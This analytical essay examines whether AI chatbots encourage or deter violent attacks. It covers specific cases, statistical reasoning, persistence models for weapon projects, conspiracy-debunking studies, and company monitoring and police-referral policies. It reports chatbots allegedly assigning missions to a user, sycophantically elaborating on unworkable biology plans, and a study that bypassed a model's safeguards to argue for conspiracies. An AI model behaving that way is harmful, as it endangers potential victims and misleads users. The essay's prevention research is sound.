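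The earliest public signs of her intent are the violent scenarios from June 2025, which may have been fantasies with no plan behind them. She apparently raised the subject herself, so ChatGPT probably did not give her the idea, whereas Gemini allegedly gave Jonathan Gavalas his missions. ChatGPT's replies may still have helped turn a fantasy into a decision.

The full logs might show when her language changed, and whether the change followed approval, a refusal or something in her life. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal all the quoted conversations and allowed only narrow redactions, including for guidance on weapons. The complete logs are not public while the two sides negotiate over them. Corley said a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

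### Why most teenage attackers will have used a chatbot

In each of these cases, the attacker used a chatbot. That alone is very weak evidence that chatbots encourage attacks, because so many people use them. Engadget cites a Pew Research finding that 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used one. If chatbots had no effect on violence, and teenage attackers were otherwise like their peers, we would still expect about 64 of every 100 to have used one.

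If using chatbots made teenagers more likely to attempt an attack, users would make up a larger share of teenage attackers than of other teenagers. The table shows the expected share of users among attackers if chatbot use multiplied a teenager's chance of attempting an attack by various amounts. The second column uses Pew's figure for the share of teenagers who use chatbots, and the third assumes 90 percent.

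| Effect of chatbot use on the chance of an attack | Attackers who are users, if 64% of teenagers are | Attackers who are users, if 90% of teenagers are |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 47% | 82% |
| None | 64% | 90% |
| Doubles it | 78% | 95% |
| Triples it | 84% | 96% |

Even if using chatbots doubled a teenager's risk of committing an attack, the share of teenage attackers who used them would rise only from 64 to 78 percent. A researcher would need data on about 70 teenage attackers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If 90 percent of teenagers used chatbots, the researcher would need data on more than 200. The comparison becomes less useful as chatbots spread because there are fewer nonusers.

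Chail's case is harder to dismiss in this way, since few people had a chatbot companion in 2021. But there were many attackers around the world in those years, and it would not be very surprising if one of them happened to use Replika.

A conversation about the attack is better evidence of a chatbot's influence than a chatbot account on the attacker's phone. But people preoccupied with violence tend to bring it up wherever they can, including in diaries, web searches and conversations with friends. If a determined attacker is more likely to confide in a chatbot than someone with a passing fantasy is, attackers' logs will contain many conversations about violence even if the chatbot's replies had no influence.

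Public cases are also a selected sample. Journalists and lawyers look for the most alarming replies that chatbots gave to people who went on to kill. Lawsuits will not include people who described a plan to a chatbot, got an approving answer and lost interest the next day, or people whom a chatbot talked out of an attack.

### A comparison that would show an effect

Counting attacks before and after chatbots became popular would not help much to show whether chatbots encourage them. Suppose that 1,000 people a year seriously consider an attack and 10 go through with it. If 200 of the 1,000 confide in a chatbot, and this doubles their chance of going ahead, there will be about 12 attacks a year instead of 10. It would take years of incident records to detect a rise that small.

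A better study would compare people who were equally close to an attack but got different replies from a chatbot. Police forces and schools keep files on young people who alarmed someone by threatening violence. Researchers could match those who later attacked with those who did not, and check how many in each group had discussed violence with a chatbot and how it had answered. If approving answers were much more common among the attackers, that would be some evidence of encouragement, but not conclusive, because the more committed people might also have pushed harder for approval.

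Comparisons would be more convincing if users had not chosen which version of a chatbot they got. When a company releases a new version of its model to some users before others, people with similar thoughts get different answers for a time. The company could look at everyone who told the chatbot about wanting to attack, and compare those who happened to have the version that objected more often with the rest. Ordinary updates already change how often models object, so the study would not require anyone to design a chatbot that approves of murder.

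Attacks would still be too rare to use as the outcome. Suppose 100,000 people mentioned such a wish in a year, half to each version, and one in 10,000 of those using the stricter version attempted an attack. That would be five attempts. If the other version doubled the risk, there would be ten, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

The company would need to measure outcomes that appear in conversations, such as whether the user returned to the plan, expressed doubts or agreed to talk to someone. It would then have to assume that these outcomes reflect the user's decision about whether to attack. A user might stop mentioning a plan because they dropped it or because they learned not to mention it.

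Users can also leave. If OpenAI's account of Van Rootselaar is accurate, she threatened to leave because the new version gave her less of what she wanted. A company that counted only the people who stayed with a stricter version would be counting those who minded the chatbot's objections least, so it would overestimate how well the version worked. To avoid this, the company would have to keep counting each person under the version they started on, and find out from the police what happened to those who left.

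## Helping people persist with a plan

Someone who has decided on an attack may need little preparation for a shooting, but a weapon that takes months to make gives them many chances to lose heart, run out of money or choose something easier. Most people who start such a difficult project abandon it, and the few who continue are the most likely to succeed. A chatbot could therefore increase the number of successful attacks by helping people persist, even without teaching them anything.

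Righetti imagines ten people who are willing to spend a month on a weapon, two of whom would spend three months. A month's work gives a 10 percent chance of success and three months' work gives 50 percent, so we expect 1.8 successes. If AI lets people do three months' work in one, all ten have a 50 percent chance, and we expect five successes. Righetti uses the example to show the value of speed, but the result would be the same if AI made nobody faster and only persuaded the other eight to keep working for three months.

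### How quickly people give up

Nobody has followed a group of would-be attackers from the start to see when each one stopped. Righetti pieced together an estimate from several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Still trying at 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 CBRN plots since the Second World War | 46% | 38% | 23% | 8% |
| 14 lone-actor plots since 2001, mostly with explosives | 67% | 33% | 7% | 7% |
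| 2025 forecasting survey | 35% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| People keeping New Year's resolutions | 65% | 49% | 48% | – |
| Righetti's chosen curve | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

For the first two rows, Rose Hadshar read public accounts of the plots and judged how long each one took. The samples are small (46 percent of 13 is six plots), and the figures are minimums because many of the plots ended when police arrested someone who might have carried on. But the public record also misses most of the people who quietly gave up, which biases the figures upward.

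Righetti also used data from case files on how lone attackers in North America and Europe prepared, mainly for shootings and bombings. With the help of an AI system, Righetti guessed how many months of effort each kind of preparation might take. About 80 percent of the attackers had done things that might take a month, 40 percent things that might take two months, and 20 percent things that might take four.

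The survey figures in the table come from Righetti's main text. The appendix gives higher medians for the same survey, with 50 percent of lone actors still working at three months and 8 percent at a year. The resolution figures are only a check on whether the other numbers are plausible. Righetti treats the resolution figures as an upper limit because people report their own success and keeping to a diet is easier than building a weapon.

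Most of these estimates fit a simple curve:

share still working after t months = 1 / tᵏ

Righetti's best guess for k is 1, meaning half the people who have worked for a month go on to two months, half of those go on to four, and so on. The 90 percent range for the share who continue through each doubling is 35 to 70 percent. Righetti uses the same curve for trained biologists and novices, although people who expect to succeed might well try for longer.

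On this curve, people become less likely to quit as time passes. The same share drops out between months one and two as between months 12 and 24. Perhaps the less determined people leave early, or perhaps each month of work makes it harder to walk away, but the data can't show which. If people become more committed as they work, a little help from a chatbot in the first few weeks could have a lasting effect, whereas if they differ in determination from the start, it would have to keep supporting the ones who are inclined to quit.

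### What more persistence would be worth

The survey also asked how likely a science graduate would be to make a virus after different amounts of effort. The median answers were 0.8 percent after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after twelve. The table below applies the halving curve to those answers, and then a curve on which 70 percent of people continue through each doubling. The calculation, which is not Righetti's, assumes that nobody succeeds in under three months and that someone who stops after eight months, say, has the same chance of success as someone who stops after six.

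| Time spent | Chance of success | Share of people, if 50% continue | Contribution to success rate | Share of people, if 70% continue | Contribution to success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 0 | 67% | 0 | 43% | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 0.8% | 17% | 0.13% | 17% | 0.14% |
| 6 to 12 months | 3.5% | 8% | 0.29% | 12% | 0.42% |
| 12 months or more | 7% | 8% | 0.58% | 28% | 1.95% |
| Everyone | | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 2.5% |

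The overall success rate rises from about 1 percent to 2.5 percent, although nobody becomes more skilled. Nearly all of the increase comes from more people lasting a year. By comparison, an AI system that let everyone do the same work in half the time would raise the rate to 2 percent.

The 70 percent figure is the top of Righetti's range for people without AI, not an estimate of AI's effect. At the bottom of the range, where 35 percent continue, the success rate is 0.4 percent. Uncertainty about persistence alone therefore changes the result sixfold. The chances of success are also very uncertain, since the survey answers spanned several orders of magnitude.

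In Righetti's full model, raising the graduates' success rate from 1 to 2.5 percent would increase the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.17 to 0.23 percent. Doubling the intent rates of graduates and the general public, without changing anyone's abilities, would have about the same effect. The increase would be larger if biologists, who account for most of the risk without AI, also persisted longer.

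### Quick answers and smaller steps

A chatbot might keep someone working on a plan in at least four ways. It can supply an answer as soon as something fails, so that a setback lasts an evening instead of two weeks. It can divide a year's work into tasks small enough to start today. It can provide company for someone who is afraid to tell anyone else about the plan. And it can reassure them that the plan is going well. The first two make the work easier, so an uplift trial would partly measure their effect. Company and reassurance could keep a person going even if the technical advice were useless.

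*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of quick answers in randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first experiment, participants worked on 15 fraction problems and could skip any of them without penalty. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. They skipped fewer problems than the control group while they had it, but more once it was gone (20 percent of the last three problems, compared with 11 percent).

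That comparison was not quite fair because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, which left more weak students in the AI group. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 10 percent versus 7 percent, which could easily be due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13 percent of the last problems, compared with 5 percent for those who had asked for hints or explanations, but participants chose how to use the assistant rather than being assigned a way to use it.

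So quick answers may help people persist only while they keep getting them. If that applied to attackers, a person whose chatbot began refusing halfway through a project might give up sooner than someone who had never had help. But 15-minute arithmetic sessions are weak evidence for this, and a person with a serious grievance could switch to another chatbot. Many failures in a physical project also have no quick answer, because the person has to repeat the work by hand.

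The trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues is more relevant to persistence because it lasted eight weeks. It found no significant effect of AI on completing a set of laboratory tasks. Participants worked without human guidance and could try each task as often as they liked. In the group with AI, 64 of 77 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, as did 64 of 76 in the group with only the internet. Those shares are nearly identical, but with groups of this size, the trial could have missed a true difference of about 12 percentage points in either direction.

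The researchers also paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. On Righetti's curve, half the people who had lasted a month would quit during the second, but only 16 percent of the trial's participants left early or missed too many sessions. Pay, a legitimate purpose and a fully equipped laboratory probably kept many of them in the trial, and an attacker working alone would have none of these.

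Participants' behavior during the sessions is more informative. People with AI were more likely to start tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them completed the step. They submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no quicker to request the right ones. This fits the idea that AI makes a daunting project easier to begin. It could equally mean that they had better information, since the trial did not measure determination separately.

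There was little sign that AI made the work less discouraging. Average frustration scores started at 5.1 in both groups and fell to 4.1 with AI and 4.5 without it, which Hong and colleagues regard as similar. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. If would-be attackers share that confidence, someone who abandoned a plan years ago might return to it, expecting a chatbot to solve the problems that stopped them.

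A similar trial could measure persistence much better if it offered a prize for success instead of an hourly wage and let people leave whenever they wanted. If half the people without AI stayed for the whole period and 70 percent of those with AI did, a trial with about 190 participants would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is not many more people than Hong and colleagues recruited. The tasks could be harmless, as long as they were slow and frustrating.

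### Evidence from coaching dieters and smokers

Trials of automated health coaching come closest to testing whether company and reassurance from an AI help people persist with a plan. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, includes a 2025 trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues, who referred 368 people at risk of diabetes to either an AI app or a program with human coaches. Of those referred to the app, 93 percent started the program and 64 percent completed it, compared with 83 and 50 percent of those referred to human coaches.

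About half of the gap in completion arose because more people started with the app than with a human coach. Among those who started, 68 percent of the app group and 61 percent of the human-coached group finished, a difference that could be due to chance. The app group's higher completion rate did not bring better health. According to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, another review, 31.7 percent of the app group met the trial's main health goal, compared with 31.9 percent of the human-coached group.

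The app tracked weight and exercise and sent notifications that adapted to the user's behavior, so it was also not much like a companion. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) found that the median user opened it on 98 days out of 330, and a quarter opened it on 34 days or fewer. Those who used it most were more likely to lose weight, but this may be because motivated people open such an app more often. The trial might still understate what AI could do for a lone attacker, because it compared the app with a human coach, and a lone attacker usually has no coach.

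Studies of smokers have tested chatbots that hold some kind of conversation. *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (2024) describes a pilot trial in which 31 percent of people who used a chatbot quit, compared with 7 percent of those who had to wait for it. The effect is large, but the waiting group had only 54 people. Users were frustrated that they couldn't ask the chatbot their own questions, a limit that current chatbots don't have.

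People may stop using a chatbot even if they can ask it questions. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (2025) describes a four-week study of 23 smokers, 16 of whom sent the chatbot at least one message. Their conversations spanned just under four days on average. In *Chatting your way to quitting* (2025), smokers became more confident that they could quit even as their experience of using the chatbot worsened, and 19 percent stayed off cigarettes throughout. The study had no randomized comparison, so we can't tell how many would have done so without the chatbot.

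Together, the health studies make it plausible that automated help gets more people to start something difficult, and perhaps to keep at it for some weeks. The effect on attackers is probably weaker. Friends and doctors want smokers to quit, and these chatbots were designed to help them do it, whereas a would-be attacker has to hide the purpose of the work or face refusals. Quitting smoking also depends mostly on willpower, so encouragement may help more with that than with a project that keeps failing for technical reasons.

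Isolation could have the opposite effect, since a person with nobody else to talk to might value a chatbot's company more than a smoker with a supportive family does. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot*, an opinion article, compares a user's attachment to a chatbot with the bond between a recruit and an intelligence officer. Its author sells a product for detecting such influence and offers no measurements of it. The article reports that the boy who attacked his school in Pirkkala used ChatGPT in hundreds of sessions over four months. Someone preparing for violence can therefore keep using a chatbot far longer than the smokers did, but nobody knows whether this boy would have given up without it.

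### Reasons AI might shorten a plot

An honest chatbot could end some projects in the first week by telling a novice that the plan will not work, but models do not reliably do this. *Bio hazards*, a 2026 press article, reports that Anthropic's own evaluators found its models sycophantic about biology. When experts proposed an unworkable idea, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly instead of suggesting an alternative. One evaluator found that Claude Mythos had proposed steps that would "guarantee failure".

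Flattery of this sort could keep someone busy for months on a project that was never going to work, which would increase persistence but reduce the chance of success. Honest criticism might mostly stop people who would have failed anyway, so it would reduce attempts more than successful attacks. A more determined person could use it to fix the plan. So a more truthful chatbot would not necessarily be safer, unless it also refused to help.

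People may also drop a difficult plan because they find an easier one. Righetti suggests this is one reason so few would spend long on a biological weapon when simpler means, such as conventional explosives, exist. Aum Shinrikyo switched in this way from biological to chemical weapons, and some plotters in Binder's data moved on to conventional attacks. A chatbot that compared the options frankly might lead people to switch sooner. That would reduce the risk of an epidemic but might increase the risk of a bombing.

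Longer preparation also gives the police, relatives and neighbors more time to notice it, but this protection seems fairly weak against people who work alone. Righetti cites a 2015 study in which lone actors went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, and 80 percent lasted more than a year. Members of terrorist groups lasted 370 days on average. It is unclear how active the lone actors were during that time, and people the police never caught would have lasted even longer.

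Suppose that the police catch one in five people within a year, at a steady rate. The success rates of 1.0 and 2.5 percent in the earlier calculation would fall to about 0.85 and 2.1 percent, so most of the gain from greater persistence would remain. (Righetti counts arrests separately, as part of operational success, so an analyst using the full model should not subtract them twice.)

Even that may overstate the protection if a chatbot replaces the people who would have raised the alarm. HSToday argues that private conversations with AI produce none of the signals that police and threat-assessment teams usually rely on. A plotter who confides only in a chatbot could then work for an extra six months at less risk of detection than one who talks to friends. But the company that runs the chatbot may have a record of every message. Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI banned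 the attacker's account because of what it had seen there.

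## Whether chatbots can reduce or reveal violent intent

A chatbot could also lower the number of attackers. It might argue someone out of a belief, refuse to help or suggest a counselor, and its records might let the police stop a plan. Whether this outweighs any encouragement it gives depends partly on which users it encourages. Suppose that 200 people who are considering an attack confide in a chatbot, and that two of them would otherwise go through with it. If the chatbot doubled the risk for 20 of them and halved it for the other 180, we would expect 1.3 attacks instead of two. But if those 20 were the most dangerous and accounted for half the original risk, we would expect 2.5 attacks, even though the chatbot lowered the risk for nine users in ten.

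### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

The best evidence that a chatbot can weaken a firmly held belief comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, and people rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something else.

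Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27 percent of people ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and belief had not recovered two months later. Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but the overall drop is still about 20 percent.

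The effect was weaker among the people who most resemble extremists. Among those who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview, belief in it fell by about 6 points, with a 95 percent interval from almost 0 to 11.

Other experiments have repeated the basic result. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that it holds even when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* extends it to conspiracy theories about health, using one of Anthropic's Claude models. The test closest to extremist ideology is Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, which the Anti-Defamation League published.

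*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations work by removing one feature at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. In the first experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points with the standard chatbot but by only 3.8 with one told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, though the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 6 points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation.

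If the method works mainly through evidence, it should be most useful against grievances that rest on a false claim, but many do not. Jaswant Singh Chail wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre, which was a real event. Guy Edward Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, thought that life was not worth its suffering, a belief that fact-checking could not have settled. An argument about what violence would achieve might have dissuaded either man, but these experiments did not test that kind of argument.

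Evidence can also push people the other way. One-sided facts accounted for most of the hardening of political opinions in the sycophancy experiments. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers bypassed a model's safeguards and told it to argue for a conspiracy theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points, about as much as it fell when the model argued against one. The direction of the change therefore depends on the model's instructions, and everyday chatbots are not instructed to argue with users.

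Chatbots may be able to persuade even people who distrust them. In pooled data from three of the conspiracy experiments, belief in the conspiracies fell by nearly 11 points even among people with fairly low trust in AI. Distrust may still weaken the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots persuade people less when they seem politically biased, and many extremists presumably think that technology companies are against them.

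*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Discussing conspiracy theories about each event with a chatbot reduced belief in them by about 7 points more than talking about something unrelated.

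The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, which did not change. It averaged about 12 in both groups, so it had little room to fall. The sample evidently included few people who favored violence, and an experiment on people who do might turn out differently. Still, this is a direct example of a chatbot changing a belief about a violent event without changing support for violence.

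The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk conversations had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

### People at real risk of violence

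The participants in these experiments were mostly American adults who take surveys online, and none were recruited because they were at risk of committing violence. They agreed to discuss their beliefs with a chatbot. Someone planning an attack may be less willing to do that, or may already have spent months talking to a chatbot that agrees with him.

Organizations that work to prevent extremism have started to explore chatbots, but they have little evidence so far. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, January 2026) describes their use in the field as "largely empirically untested". Blasiak, a researcher at TU Vienna, works with groups in violence prevention, youth work and deradicalization. The early findings come from workshops and interviews with these groups' staff, so they show what practitioners think of the idea but don't establish whether a chatbot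 can change a client's mind.

The practitioners agreed that chatbots should help people reach a human counselor, not replace one. They worried about who would run such a system and what would happen to the information people disclosed. A badly timed message, or finding out that a supposed person was a chatbot, might permanently discourage someone from seeking help. Blasiak recommends using chatbots only for low-risk people at an early stage, which is sensible but would exclude anyone already planning an attack.

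A modest trial could still be informative. Prevention programs could offer a chatbot to a randomly chosen group of the people who contact them online, and record who comes to a first meeting with a counselor. If 50 percent came without the chatbot and 65 percent with it, a trial with about 340 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would study people the programs are trying to reach, though it would not show that the chatbot had prevented an attack.

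### Refusing, redirecting and ending the conversation

Far more potential attackers will use a general-purpose chatbot than a specialized one, because it has more users. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that could enable violence, to calm people in distress, and to direct them to crisis services, professionals or people they trust. The company has published no evidence on how often people follow this advice.

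*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, and will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm the attacks did. It will reduce the practical information about weapons that it gives teenagers, even when they show no sign of violent intent.

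Some attackers imitate earlier ones, so fewer people might want to commit attacks if chatbots gave less detail about past attackers. The effect is probably small while the same details are available elsewhere online.

Ending a conversation prevents a chatbot from encouraging a user's violent plan, but it also removes a chance to change his mind. A chatbot could partly serve both aims by giving one good answer before closing the chat. This might work because a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation in *Just the Facts*, but nobody has tested it on a person with a violent plan.

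### What attackers disclose

Lone actors often tell someone what they intend to do. Estimates of the share who do so range from 21 to 76 percent, depending on what researchers count. Including hints and vague threats as well as explicit statements about a planned attack gives a higher figure.

Some attackers now tell a chatbot about their violent intentions. If they also tell friends, there are more chances to stop them, but if they tell the chatbot instead, the outcome depends on whether the company notices and acts. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) reviewed five cases from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that in nearly all of them, the usual counterterrorism methods could not have detected the attacker's use of AI. Varga's firm developed software for monitoring such conversations, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

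These estimates are also based on people who attacked or tried to, so they measure how often attackers disclose a plan. A company that reads an alarming message needs to know how often people who describe a plan go on to attack. That rate is certainly much lower, because so many people write about violence in fiction, jokes or anger.

### What companies scan for and when they call the police

OpenAI uses automated systems to scan what users write and do, including classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless". Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context and look for patterns in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

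CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes an earlier version of this process, a 2025 policy under which human moderators reviewed threats to others and OpenAI might contact the police if a threat was imminent. The company seems to have since changed how it applies the standard. In April 2026 it said that a user need not name a target, a method and a time to be referred to the police. According to Varga, OpenAI has also said that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker's banned account to the police.

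OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not disclose how many referrals led to charges or concerned a threat to a particular person (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, so the company may now refer users to the authorities more often than the authorities request users' conversations.

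OpenAI cited the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He was released on August 13, after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates place the arrest in June, before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on.

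His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have jailed a man for something he would never have done. Either way, a court can't tell without the replies whether ChatGPT discouraged him or went along with him.

Anthropic also reports some users to the police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such referrals within six weeks. The other involved an alleged threat against the company's chief executive. According to Brinsa, Anthropic has published no threshold for making these referrals.

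Companies set these policies themselves and can change them at any time. Varga wrote in July 2026 that no regulation had required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account. The lawsuits over that shooting may help determine whether American law imposes a duty to report even without such a regulation.

### Why most alarms would be false

Screening a very large population for a very rare intention produces mostly false alarms, even with an accurate classifier. The share of flagged people who really are planning an attack is

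share = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of users who are planning one, s is the chance that the classifier flags such a person, and f is the chance that it flags anyone else.

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them, or one in a million, write about a mass-casualty attack they are seriously planning. Over a year, a classifier flags 90 percent of these planners and 0.1 percent of everyone else. Reviewers read the flagged conversations and pass on 80 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the others to investigators, who refer 80 percent of the real cases they receive and 5 percent of the others to the police.

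| Stage | People planning an attack | Other people | Share who are planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 72 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |
| Referred to the police | 58 | 50 | About half |

If the company called the police about everyone the classifier flagged, more than 99.9 percent of the reports would be false. The second stage cuts false alarms a hundredfold and loses only 18 of the real cases. Its workload is also manageable, at about 275 conversations a day (100,000 a year). But every stage misses some planners, and in total the company misses 42 of the 100.

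This depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the classifier. A novelist's murder scene that the classifier flagged by mistake might mislead a reviewer too, because both see the same text. If reviewers forwarded 10 percent of the harmless cases instead of 1 percent, the investigators would refer about 500 harmless people along with the 58 planners, and only one report in ten would identify a planner. Information from outside the conversation, such as a school's concerns or a record of buying weapons, would help more than another reading of the same messages, but usually only the police can get it.

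Any estimate of the classifier's errors must also cover a whole year of each person's messages. If 100 million users each had 200 conversations a year, and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, it would produce 20 million false alarms a year.

The assumed rate of one planner in a million is probably too high as well. At the American rate of mass shootings, 100 million users would include only eight attackers a year. The final stage would then find about five of them, and only one in 12 of its reports would be correct.

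But companies also look for people planning other kinds of violence. If one user in 10,000 were seriously planning violence of any kind, the first two stages alone would pass on 7,200 real cases and 1,000 false ones. OpenAI's search may be closer to this broader one, since its two published examples are the Brazilian case and a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, or 800 a year. Even if ChatGPT had a billion users, that would be ten times the American rate of mass shootings per person, so most of the referrals are probably about other kinds of violence or about people who would never have attacked anyone.

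### Objections to monitoring

After a false report, the police may search someone's home or hold him for weeks, and a teenager may lose a place at school. In the example, 50 harmless people a year would face this so that 58 planners could be found. Many people would accept that, but far fewer would accept it if 500 harmless people were reported. The company can't choose between these outcomes without knowing its error rates, and outsiders can't judge its choice unless it publishes them.

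Privacy is a separate objection that applies even if nobody calls the police. Employees in the example would read the private conversations of 100,000 harmless people a year, many of whom wrote in distress. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), revised in November, include a notice that the company monitors use "with privacy safeguards in place", but Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticized OpenAI after the April announcement for disclosing little about how its detection system works. Varga wants companies to track how a user's conversations change over weeks or months, looking for growing fixation or rehearsal of an attack. That might separate planners from novelists better than any single message could, but it would require closer surveillance of everyone else.

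People who know that a company reads their messages may also move to a model that nobody monitors, such as one they run on their own computer. If half the planners in the example did so, the company would find 29 instead of 58, but it would make as many false reports as before. The planners who left would probably be the most careful, but not every attacker is careful. The Tumbler Ridge attacker went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her.

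The people most likely to stop confiding in a chatbot may be those who never meant to hurt anyone. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot because he can't face telling a doctor, and fear of the police could end the only conversation he is having about them. OpenAI recognized this in its 2025 policy for users at risk of suicide, whom it did not automatically refer to the police. But some users are at risk of both suicide and violence. Jonathan Gavalas and the Tumbler Ridge attacker both killed themselves, and a user thinking about both suicide and murder can't easily tell which rule applies to him.

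A company could check whether users mention violent thoughts less often after it announces a stricter reporting policy. If they do, the company would still have to find out, perhaps with an anonymous survey, whether they were telling a counselor, another chatbot or no one instead.
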